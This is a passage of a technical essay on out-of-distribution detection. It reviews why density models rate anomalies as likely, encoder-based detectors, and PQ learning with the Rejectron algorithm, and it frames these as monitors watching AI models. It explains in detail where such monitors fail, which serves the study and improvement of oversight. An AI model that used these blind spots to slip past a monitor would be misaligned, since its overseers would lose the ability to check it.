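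In the 2018 experiment, Glow mapped the house numbers to vectors slightly farther from the center of its Gaussian than those of the photographs. Their Gaussian density was therefore slightly lower, but the volume factor more than made up the difference. A test that measured only the vectors' distance from the expected radius flagged just 35% of batches of 25 SVHN images. If the typical set explains anything here, it has to be the typical set in the space of images, which can't be visualized directly.

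Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose normal inputs are long strings of independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 75%. The all-ones string is the most probable, but the typical set excludes it because typical strings are about 75% ones. Swapping one typical string for the all-ones string gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. So an input isn't anomalous just because it falls outside a small set that contains nearly all the probability.

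Another problem in practice is that a monitor has only the typical set of its learned model. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) shows on synthetic data that this set often overlaps little with the true typical set, and proposes intersecting the typical sets of several models. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) adapts the idea to single inputs.

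### Simple images and neighboring pixels

House numbers and handwritten digits, which got higher likelihoods than photographs and clothing, are also simpler images. Serrà and colleagues' explanation is that flows give higher likelihoods to simpler images, so the monitor should correct for complexity, which it can measure with an ordinary compression program. Suppose a flow needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a photograph and 2.4 for a house number, while the compressor needs 4 and 2. The flow needs 0.5 fewer bits than the compressor for the photograph but 0.4 more for the house number, so the monitor flags the house number. *Resultant* (2024) points out that complexity can't explain failures on pairs of datasets that are about equally complex.

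Kirichenko and colleagues trace the high likelihood of simple images to how flows predict pixels from one another. Each layer of the flows they study keeps some pixels fixed, uses them to predict the others, subtracts the prediction, and magnifies what remains. A better prediction leaves less behind, so the layer can magnify it more without pushing the final vector too far out. This magnification raises the likelihood through the volume factor. In the standard design, the fixed pixels form a checkerboard, so a layer can predict each missing pixel from its immediate neighbors. A flow trained only on images of clothing can do this just as well for handwritten digits. Pixels in large patches of one color are the easiest to predict, which is why simple images score so well.

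Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to remove these shortcuts. Making each layer predict the bottom half of the image from the top half wasn't enough, because the first layer learned to encode information about the top half in the bottom half, and later layers decoded it. A masking pattern that made this harder and a narrow bottleneck in the prediction networks each gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. For flows trained on faces, the same changes narrowed the gap, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood when the bottleneck was used. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect moved in the predicted direction. It applies directly only to flows of this design, though they expect much of it to hold for others.

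PixelCNN models seem to have a similar weakness. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trained a PixelCNN++ on images of clothing and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black background pixels.

The failure also depends on the kind of data. On tables of measurements, where each column already has a meaning, the flows of Kirichenko and colleagues assigned higher likelihood to normal data than to anomalies. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines the same contrast between tables and images. Kirichenko and colleagues also had some success with images when they trained flows on a pre-trained network's representations instead of on pixels.

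### Entropy and thin regions

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, attribute the failure to entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode data from a source using a perfect model of it. With any other model, the average is the data's entropy plus a penalty (the KL divergence) for the mismatch. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so a model tends to rate low-entropy anomalies as more likely unless the penalty is large enough to offset their lower entropy.

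Even a perfect model of the normal inputs can fail this way. Suppose every coordinate of a normal input is an independent Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the anomalies are the same except that their standard deviation is 0.5. The model's average surprisal (negative log-likelihood) on normal inputs equals their entropy, 2.05 bits per coordinate. Its average surprisal on the anomalies is only 1.51 bits, which is their entropy of 1.05 plus a penalty of 0.46 for the mismatch between the two distributions. Lower surprisal means higher likelihood, so the model rates the anomalies as more likely than normal inputs.

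The 2018 figures allow a similar calculation for house numbers. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits for them, so their entropy is at most that, sampling error aside. The CIFAR-10 model needs 2.389, so the penalty is at least 0.33 bits. To make an average house number less likely than an average held-out photograph, the penalty would have to be at least 1.41. Entropy explains why the required penalty is so large, but not why the model's actual penalty is so small. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs contains no house numbers, a perfect model of it would give them a density of zero, and the penalty would be infinite.

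Kamkari and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of how a model can come close to the true distribution and still get this wrong. A model in three dimensions could put nearly all its probability on a flat sheet one unit square and a billionth of a unit thick, and the remaining millionth on a distant thread one unit long and a billionth of a unit wide and thick. The thread has a millionth of the sheet's probability in a billionth of its volume, so its density is a thousand times as high. Yet samples from the model would hardly ever come from the thread. On this account, house numbers are like the thread because they vary in fewer ways than photographs do.

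It also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If anomalies vary in *more* ways than the training data, a model can assign them high density only by also assigning them a lot of probability, and then it would generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues turned this into a monitor. They estimate how many directions the learned distribution extends in around each input by counting the flow's stretching factors that are not close to zero. The monitor flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but the distribution extends in few directions around it. This raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936 without outside data or a second model. Diffusion models showed the same failure and improved by a similar amount, from 0.064 to 0.944. These scores are somewhat inflated because the monitor has two thresholds and the calculation uses the best pair at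 each false positive rate. A developer without examples of anomalies couldn't identify that pair.

### Would a perfect density model work?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if the developer knew the true density exactly. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates used to record the inputs. Recording sensor readings as logarithms, for example, changes their densities. Such a change can reverse a monitor's verdicts about which inputs are anomalous.

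Suppose normal readings x lie between 0 and 1 and have density 2x, so readings near 0 are rare. An engineer could instead record z = f(x) for any increasing function f. This loses no information, since anyone can recover x from z. The density of z is the density of x divided by the slope f′(x), which measures how much f spreads nearby readings apart.

- Recording z = x² means dividing 2x by 2x. The density is 1 everywhere, and no reading looks stranger than any other.
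- Recording z = x⁴ means dividing 2x by 4x³. The density is 1/(2x²), which is highest for readings near 0.

Suppose the monitor has a perfect density model in either coordinate system and flags the 5% of normal readings with the lowest density. It flags values of x below 0.224 in the original coordinates, but values of x above 0.975 after the engineer switches to x⁴.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this can happen with any true density that is positive everywhere. For practically any ranking of the inputs, some change of coordinates makes the density follow that ranking, and stretching a single dimension is enough. Typicality tests have the same problem because they also use the density. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, so knowing that a flow's vectors follow a standard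 Gaussian doesn't help.

Le Lan and Dinh think a good method should give the same answer in any coordinates when it has unlimited data, as an ideal classifier would. A ratio of two densities does, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same slope, which cancels. If the comparison density is uniform in x, the ratio at x is 2x. In the coordinates z = x⁴ the two densities are 1/(2x²) and 1/(4x³), and the ratio is still 2x. But the developer still has to choose the comparison density, and they acknowledge that this means guessing how anomalies are distributed.

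Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the failure to the model. They think it is reasonable to assume that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, even in infinitely many samples. The true density of a house number is then zero. A change of coordinates divides that density by a slope, which leaves it at zero, so no change of coordinates can raise it above the density of a photograph. On this view, a perfect model would detect house numbers perfectly, and Glow fails because it models the distribution imperfectly.

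A tiny error can make a density model rate anomalies as more likely than normal inputs. In their example, there are a million equally likely normal inputs and 10,000 anomalies that never occur. A model moves 1% of the probability from the normal inputs to the anomalies. Each anomaly now has probability 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, and each normal input has slightly less, so every anomaly outranks every normal input. The average log loss on normal inputs is 13.8255, against 13.8155 for the perfect model. With only 100 anomalies, the model needs to move just 0.01% of the probability, and the loss rises by 0.0001. Nearly all developers judge density models by their likelihood on held-out normal data, and they would consider such a model excellent.

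Kamkari and colleagues reject this explanation because they consider a poor fit inconsistent with their finding that the models rate anomalies as more likely than the models' own generated samples. I don't think this objection works.

The same thing happens in the million-input example, where nearly every sample from the faulty model is a normal input even though each normal input has a lower probability than any anomaly.

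Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs would make every image possible, so nobody should be confident that the two sources don't overlap. That is true of Gaussian noise, but developers usually train flows with uniform noise smaller than one step of pixel brightness, as Kirichenko and colleagues describe, which can't turn a picture of a frog into one of a house number. Estimation error therefore looks like the better explanation for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede that nobody can test their assumption. Even a perfect model can fail when anomalies could also appear in normal data, as in the example of the two Gaussians.

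The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both conclude that a developer has to say something about which anomalies matter. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no score for single inputs can beat guessing against every possible kind of anomaly, even with perfect knowledge of the distribution of normal data. For example, suppose the normal data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian, and the anomalies are the same points with signs flipped so that they all land in the upper right or lower left quadrant. The distribution has changed a great deal, but each point is as far from the center as before, so its density is the same and a monitor that uses density has an AUROC of 0.5.

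A better density model would therefore fix the failure on house numbers only if it were more accurate where there is no training data. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for that. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model with bounded density, there is another that gives the training images the same likelihood and gives any chosen set of anomalies an arbitrarily high density. Both models score equally well on the training objective. Training can correct the failure if it includes examples of the anomalies. Kirichenko and colleagues succeeded in training flows to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one, so capacity wasn't the obstacle. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did the same with a PixelCNN++ without lowering its likelihood on normal images.

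A worse density model can make a better monitor. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so that they knew the true density. They then partly trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fit the samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected celebrity faces as anomalies with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

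### Repairs and their failures

Ren and colleagues developed their fix for a medical problem. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will encounter uncatalogued species, and it should not assign them to known ones. The researchers trained a density model on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016, using fragments 250 letters long. Likelihood detected the new classes with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C letters in a fragment, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a class is new.

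Their solution is to train a second model of the same design on corrupted data, made by randomly changing about 10% to 20% of the letters. Corruption destroys the patterns specific to the known bacteria but leaves general statistics, such as the share of G and C, largely intact. The monitor's score is the log likelihood under the first model minus the log likelihood under the second, so whatever both models capture equally well cancels. The AUROC rose to 0.755, though a new bacterium would still look more familiar than a known one about a quarter of the time. The gains were much larger on images, where the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits.

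Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using other anomalies: bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, gray versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and pictures of letters. A laboratory would already have last year's discoveries, but many developers have nothing comparable. Ren and colleagues say that simulated anomalies can also be used.

Kamkari and colleagues compared several fixes on the same flows, and their tests included pairs of datasets on which plain likelihood already worked. The table gives the AUROC for each.

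| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on faces | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 | Trained on SVHN, tested on faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

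The complexity correction fixes the well-known failure but does badly in two cases where uncorrected likelihood already worked. The likelihood ratio does badly throughout, although Ren and colleagues reported a score of 0.931 with a PixelCNN++, so its success seems to depend on the type of density model. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that researchers had fitted these corrections to the dataset pairs where likelihood was known to fail and left out the easy ones.

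*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports similar results for a variational autoencoder trained on clothing. The complexity correction raised the AUROC on handwritten digits from 0.165 to 0.932. On pure static it lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.490, probably because static is as hard for a compressor as for the model, so the two scores cancel.

Choi and colleagues had proposed another repair, which trains several density models and penalizes inputs on which their likelihoods disagree. Nalisnick and colleagues couldn't reproduce its reported performance, and Ren and colleagues, using five models, got an AUROC of 0.221 for distinguishing images of clothing from images of digits.

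These results don't fit the idea that a monitor succeeds by being more capable than the model it watches. Flows often have hundreds of millions of parameters, far more than sorting small photographs into ten classes requires, yet they did worse than guessing. An off-the-shelf compression program, which has learned nothing from the training data, improved their results on house numbers more than an ensemble of five flows did. The compressor helped because it supplied a rough model of images in general, and it made results worse when that model was wrong for the anomalies being tested.

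### Work since 2024

Later researchers have mostly kept the density model and looked for something better to compute from it. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) applies the likelihood ratio to language models, where perplexity scores are based on plain likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests whether the vectors a flow computes resemble noise, as they should. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that typicality tests, complexity corrections and likelihood ratios all reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. It proposes a test for batches of inputs that keeps the likelihoods from every node in the model.

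Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still treats the original failure as a problem to fix. The method keeps a memory bank of normal images and adds more noise to an input the less it resembles them. Noise makes an image more complex, which lowers its likelihood, so anomalies score below normal images without retraining the flow. The ordering stays correct even if the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, and in that case the detection must come from the comparison with the memory bank.

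## Detectors built on the features of a large pre-trained model

Density models gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs partly because they had learned how neighboring pixels vary but little about what the pictures showed. A developer can instead run each input through a large pre-trained network, called an encoder, and model the vectors it outputs rather than the pixels. The encoder's parameters stay frozen, and a much smaller program, the detector, learns what the vectors of normal inputs look like and scores new ones. The monitor includes both the encoder and the detector, so the computation it adds depends heavily on whether the developer is running the encoder anyway.

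### The Mahalanobis distance

The simplest detector stores the mean μ of the normal vectors and their covariance matrix Σ. It scores a new vector z by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write this as a sum over perpendicular directions along which the normal vectors vary without correlation. Each term is the squared distance of z from the mean along one direction, divided by the variance in that direction. A deviation therefore counts for more in a direction where normal inputs hardly vary.

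Suppose the vectors have two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. The variance is then 1.8 along the diagonal where the features rise together and 0.2 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. An input at (2, 2) lies on the first diagonal at a squared distance of 8 from the mean, so its score is 8/1.8, or 4.4. An input at (1, −1) lies on the second at a squared distance of 2, so its score is 2/0.2, or 10. The second input is half as far from the mean, and neither of its features is unusual alone, but one is high while the other is low, which is unusual for features that normally rise together. If the normal vectors are Gaussian, about 11% of them score above the first input and 0.7% above the second. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% would flag only the second.

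With class labels, the detector can store one mean per class, share a single covariance among them, and use the distance to the nearest mean. This helps when the classes form separate clusters. If two classes center on −5 and 5 along some axis, each with a standard deviation of 1, a vector at 0 is at the overall mean, so it scores 0 without labels and 25 with them.

### What the detector adds to the cost

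Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, attached detectors to Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters. Averaging the model's activations over a request gives a vector of 2,560 numbers. A label-free Mahalanobis detector stores 2,560 numbers for the mean and 3,278,080 for the distinct entries of the covariance matrix, together equal to less than 0.1% of the language model's parameter count.

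The difference in computation is larger. Scoring a vector takes about 6.6 million multiplications. The language model does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so reading a 100-token request takes about 400 billion, or 60,000 times as many. The model has to read the request anyway to answer it.

Barkley and colleagues also built a more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, by training a diffusion model with about 8 million parameters on the vectors. Training took two minutes on one graphics card. The detector adds about 5.4 milliseconds per request and can reject a request before the language model starts writing a response.

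### Likelihood on representations

Density models also do better on an encoder's vectors than on pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it showed the familiar failure of assigning house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs. When they trained a diffusion model on the vectors that a small CIFAR-10 classifier computes from the same photographs, the house numbers became less likely.

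The diffusion model maps each vector along a smooth path to a point of Gaussian noise. It then computes the vector's likelihood from that point's Gaussian density and a volume factor, much as a normalizing flow does, so the improvement doesn't come from a new definition of likelihood.

The larger test used ImageNet-1K (photographs in a thousand classes) as normal data and four other collections as anomalies. The encoder was a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a much bigger labelled collection. Without using labels itself, the diffusion model reached an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.925 for a detector that measures the distance to nearby training vectors. The class version of the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.960. When the diffusion model also received the encoder's predicted class, it reached 0.964, compared with 0.962 for the best rival.

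Likelihood without labels did less well on three convolutional encoders, an older design, with an average AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83, against 0.85 to 0.90 for the nearest-neighbor detector. Ding and colleagues suspect that these encoders' longer vectors, of 2,048 or 2,560 numbers instead of 768, need a more expressive density model.

The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of detector. MAE and DINO are encoders of the same size and design, both trained on ImageNet-1K without labels. MAE learned by filling in hidden patches of an image, and DINO by matching different crops of the same image. Three detectors had average AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.67 with MAE, and between 0.87 and 0.90 with DINO. Since size and data were equal, the difference has to come from the training tasks.

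In a medical test, the normal inputs were images of tissue without tumors and the anomalies were images of tissue with tumors. DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs, gave an AUROC of about 0.61 with every detector. A smaller encoder trained on tissue images gave between 0.76 and 0.85.

### Detection as encoders grow

Much of the interest in large encoders comes from *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021). They used CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, a notoriously hard pair because the two differ only in their classes. The best previous AUROC was about 0.85. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, to classify CIFAR-100, then applied the class version of the Mahalanobis distance to its last hidden layer. This raised the AUROC to 0.955, and a hybrid design reached 0.962. The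 researchers also tried the task themselves and scored 0.96.

Better classification doesn't explain the gain. A convolutional network pre-trained on the same collection classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than the transformer (91.6% against 91.0%) but had a lower AUROC, 0.901.

Pre-trained encoders may score well partly because their training data included the anomalous classes. ImageNet-21K, for example, has many photographs of cats, ships and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes. Li and colleagues found signs of this effect in a comparison of 54 models on ImageNet-OOD, a test set of objects outside the thousand ImageNet-1K classes. The test photographs come from ImageNet-21K, and models pre-trained on that collection had a much higher AUROC than others of nearly equal accuracy. An encoder pre-trained on the "unseen" classes is a reasonable choice for a real monitor, but its score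 is a poor guide to how well it will detect classes that are new to it.

Barkley and colleagues asked whether newer encoders still need labels and further training. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 with a frozen DINOv3-L, an image encoder trained without labels. The table gives AUROCs for the plain Mahalanobis detector with three sizes of DINOv3. In the last column, the normal data are photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, and the anomalies are from NINCO, a hand-checked set of other objects.

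| Encoder | Approximate parameters | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 20 million | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.700 |
| DINOv3-B | 90 million | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.800 |
| DINOv3-L | 300 million | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.908 |

Larger encoders make detection much better on the hard pairs and slightly worse on the easy one. The choice of detector also matters less with a larger encoder. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between ReSCOPED and the Mahalanobis detector was 0.093 with the smallest encoder and 0.005 with the largest.

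Results on text are less consistent. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for recognizing requests outside an assistant's known topics rose from 0.856 to 0.903 as the Qwen3 model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But for telling film reviews from other text, the AUROC was 0.965 with BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, and 0.951 with the largest Qwen3 model.

These detectors also work with much less data than the theory of learning a Gaussian would suggest. DINOv3-L produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, for which the d²/ε² rule gives about 100 million examples at an ε of 0.1, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. A detector only has to score anomalies above normal inputs, which doesn't require an accurate density. Barkley and colleagues also add a small constant to every variance, which keeps the detector from giving enormous weight to directions that the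 training vectors barely cover.

Janiak and colleagues tested Mahalanobis detectors on a wide range of image encoders and found only a mild trend toward better detection with more pre-training data and larger models. Encoders that were more than ten points more accurate at classification were often no better at detection. In one comparison, which used a version of the detector that rescales the feature vectors' lengths, moving from a base-size to a large vision transformer cut the share of missed anomalies from 35.8% to 25.3%, at a threshold that passes 95% of normal photographs. The same change in the DeiT3 family of encoders cut it only from 35.5% to 33.4%.

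They did find a statistic that correlates with how well an encoder will work and can be computed from normal data alone. It is the number of directions in which vectors vary locally, multiplied by how steeply the variances fall off within each class. Lower values are associated with better detection. A developer could use it to compare encoders before observing any anomalies.

### Features that discard what makes an input strange

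The main objection to this approach is that training an encoder for a task does not require it to keep information the task doesn't need. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two features, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors, so the best classifier ignores x₂. The input (1, 1000) is far outside the training data, but a detector built on features that discard x₂ could not distinguish it from an ordinary input with x₁ = 1.

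A detector on the raw features gives this input a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1,000,001. If the encoder has kept only x₁, the distance is 1, which is ordinary. Whether that is a failure depends on what x₂ measures. If both features are medical readings, a value of 1,000 should raise a flag. If x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it, and a flag would be a nuisance. It is impossible to tell from the training data which case applies.

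To remedy this, they add a training penalty that keeps the classifier's output from becoming insensitive to changes in the input. The penalty helped in their experiments, but they concede that the argument for it is speculative, since it does nothing for changes to which the output is already insensitive. It can also make accurate classification harder, because the network has to respond to changes that may be irrelevant.

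Training without labels doesn't remove the problem. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, consider inputs made of two independent parts and a training task that depends only on the first. They prove that an encoder which keeps only what the task needs retains no information about the second part. If the second part determines whether an input belongs to a new class, no detector built on that encoder can do better than guessing. In their example, a network learned from unlabeled pictures of faces, and a detector built on it failed to flag new facial expressions. Heatmaps of the network's sensitivity showed little response around the eyebrows and mouth.

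The theorem applies to perfect compression, which real training may not achieve, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Yang and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks hide the problem because the normal and anomalous inputs usually come from different datasets and differ in many ways besides their class. They propose randomly dividing the classes of a single dataset into normal and anomalous ones.

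### The case that these detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues go further, arguing that a detector built on a classifier's features measures whether the features are unusual, not whether the input comes from a new source. In one small example, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much like cats.

To measure it in larger networks, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of correctly labeled normal inputs and anomalies. No real monitor would have those labels, so the classifier's AUROC estimates the best that any detector could do with those features. They estimated the error of over 5% for the largest encoder, ViT-G/14, this way.

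Real detectors fell well short of even this limit, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to irrelevant features. Suppose an anomaly differs from normal inputs by four standard deviations in one direction and is ordinary in every other. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.995. A detector that sums the squared deviations in 768 directions gives normal inputs an average score of 768, with a standard deviation of 39. The anomaly's difference adds only 16 to the average score, so the AUROC falls to 0.61.

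Using the anomalies to pick the most useful directions raised the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by more than 0.10 on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on close-ups of textures and on pictures of plants and animals.

Monitors that use the classifier's uncertainty, for example by flagging an input when the highest class probability is low, have a different weakness. A normal photograph that shows two of the known objects also makes a classifier unsure, and uncertainty scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about an anomalous input. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

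One of their language tests is less convincing. It gave sentence pairs written about image captions to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that passed 95% of normal inputs, the monitor also passed about 95% of the new pairs, so it did no better than chance. However, the new pairs pose the same task, and a developer may be happy for the model to answer them.

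Larger models also produce better uncertainty scores, but these scores still miss many anomalies. At the threshold that passes 95% of normal photographs, a detector using the highest class probability missed 83% of ImageNet-OOD images with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% with ViT-G/14, a much larger one.

The critique also applies to likelihoods computed on features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class in the features of ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As the fit steadily worsened, detection steadily improved. By contrast, Ding and colleagues found that a better fit went with better detection for their diffusion models on DINOv2. Differences between the encoders may explain the disagreement. An accurate covariance magnifies deviations in directions where normal inputs vary little, and Janiak and colleagues found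 that those directions carry most of the useful signal in some encoders but not in others.

### How far the objection goes

Some reported failures are the fault of the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a benchmark of scanned documents on which a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The benchmark labeled memos as anomalies, but the encoder had trained on memos and the detector's normal examples included them, so the detector was correct to treat them as normal. Deleting the memos and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911.

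That doesn't vindicate detectors in general, because the same audit found no sign of the error in 23 of the 24 standard dataset pairs it covered. The exception was CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair. Clean tests also supported the objection about irrelevant features. In 19 settings, the detector's input was a summary of how an encoder's output changed when parts of the network were switched off. A linear classifier given labelled anomalies could separate them from normal inputs, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector given only normal examples matched its performance.

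It is also doubtful that developers want detectors to answer the question Li and colleagues think they should. In one of their examples, the normal data contains a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A density model that tracked every breed would rate a typical dog as a hundred times less likely than a typical cat, and that difference is useless for spotting animals of other species. They conclude that a monitor should model a coarser description of the input, which keeps the differences that matter and ideally nothing else. An encoder supplies a coarser description, but its training task determined what to leave out, and the developer may have wanted something else.

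A few labelled anomalies can correct that choice if the encoder has kept the right information. Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their transformer's vectors using ten photographs, one from each CIFAR-10 class, and the AUROC rose from 0.96 to 0.987. Labelled examples help only with the kinds of anomalies that the developer can foresee.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Such a detector needs little data, few parameters and hardly any computation. But it needs access to an encoder's features, and those features must separate strange inputs from normal ones. Whether the monitor must be more capable than the model it watches therefore depends on where the encoder comes from.

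If the watched model is a large language model, the monitor can use that model's features, but it will then miss any difference they don't capture. A monitor for a narrow model may need a separate encoder with broader training, which may be many times the size of the watched model. But the medical test suggests that relevant training matters more than size.

A better encoder is harder to find when the monitored model is the strongest of its generation, because no other model has broader knowledge overall. The model's developer can still use a generally weaker encoder trained on something the strong model's features represent poorly.

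## A classifier that may abstain: the proved cost of coping with any change in the inputs

Unlabelled inputs from deployment are easier to get than labelled anomalies, since users send them anyway, and they include any unforeseen kinds of input that have started to arrive. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) worked out what a developer can guarantee with such inputs if the classifier may abstain, meaning it declines to answer rather than risk an error. They put no limit on how the inputs may change, so their theorems show what a monitor must give up to cope with every change.

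### PQ learning

In their model, called PQ learning, the training inputs come from a distribution P and the deployed inputs from a distribution Q, and the two need not overlap at all. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier h, which is the watched model, and a set S of inputs on which h may answer. The monitor checks whether an input belongs to S and rejects it if not. With high probability, and for every P and Q, the sum of two shares must be at most ε:

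- the share of inputs from P that the monitor rejects
- the share of inputs from Q that the monitor accepts and h gets wrong

A useful guarantee has to limit both errors and rejections, because a monitor could prevent all errors by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting normal inputs by accepting everything. The limit on rejections applies to P because nobody can guarantee that the monitor will accept most inputs from Q. If every deployed input is of a new kind, the monitor may be right to reject them all. When Q is close to P, the share of inputs rejected under Q is at most the share rejected under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

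Only wrong answers count as errors, so a strange input that h handles correctly may pass. This is less demanding than detecting every OOD input. The model also relies on the assumptions that each input has the same correct answer in deployment as in training, and that the rule giving the correct answers belongs to a known class C of classifiers with finite VC dimension d.

### An interval on a line

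Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. If the training examples labelled "yes" run from 40 to 60, and the nearest ones labelled "no" are 37 and 64, then one end of the interval must lie between 37 and 40 and the other between 60 and 64. The learner abstains in those two gaps, answers everywhere else, and never makes an error.

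The problem is harder if all 1,000 training examples are labelled "no". The interval could then lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between or beyond them. A classifier that abstains in every gap rejects almost every new input, but one that answers "no" in every gap is always wrong if all the deployed inputs come from the hidden interval.

A batch of 1,000 deployed inputs solves this. The learner abstains in gaps that contain more than 31 of them and answers "no" everywhere else. At most 31 gaps can be that crowded, and a typical gap holds about 0.1% of normal inputs, so the learner abstains on up to about 3% of normal inputs (more if the crowded gaps are unusually wide). The whole interval lies in a single gap, so at most 31 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, or about 3%.

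With n examples and a limit of k inputs per gap, the share of errors is at most k/n and the share of rejections is about 1/k. The two balance at about 1/√n when k is √n. If the deployed inputs came from P, the learner could answer "no" everywhere and be wrong in only one gap, so its error would be about 1/n.

The batch is essential. A single input from the hidden interval looks like any other input that falls between two training examples, and it becomes suspicious only when many others arrive close to it. A monitor that scores each input separately, without having seen a batch, can't detect this clustering however capable it is. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans showing COVID-19, which might each look normal to a system trained on scans from before 2019 but form a conspicuous cluster. If a system has to answer immediately, its operator can still run the check once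 a day and review the rejected inputs.

### Rejectron

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose for an arbitrary class C is called Rejectron.

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. Search C for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the still-accepted deployed inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree, now and in future, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

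Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so with an ε of 1% there are at most 100 rounds.

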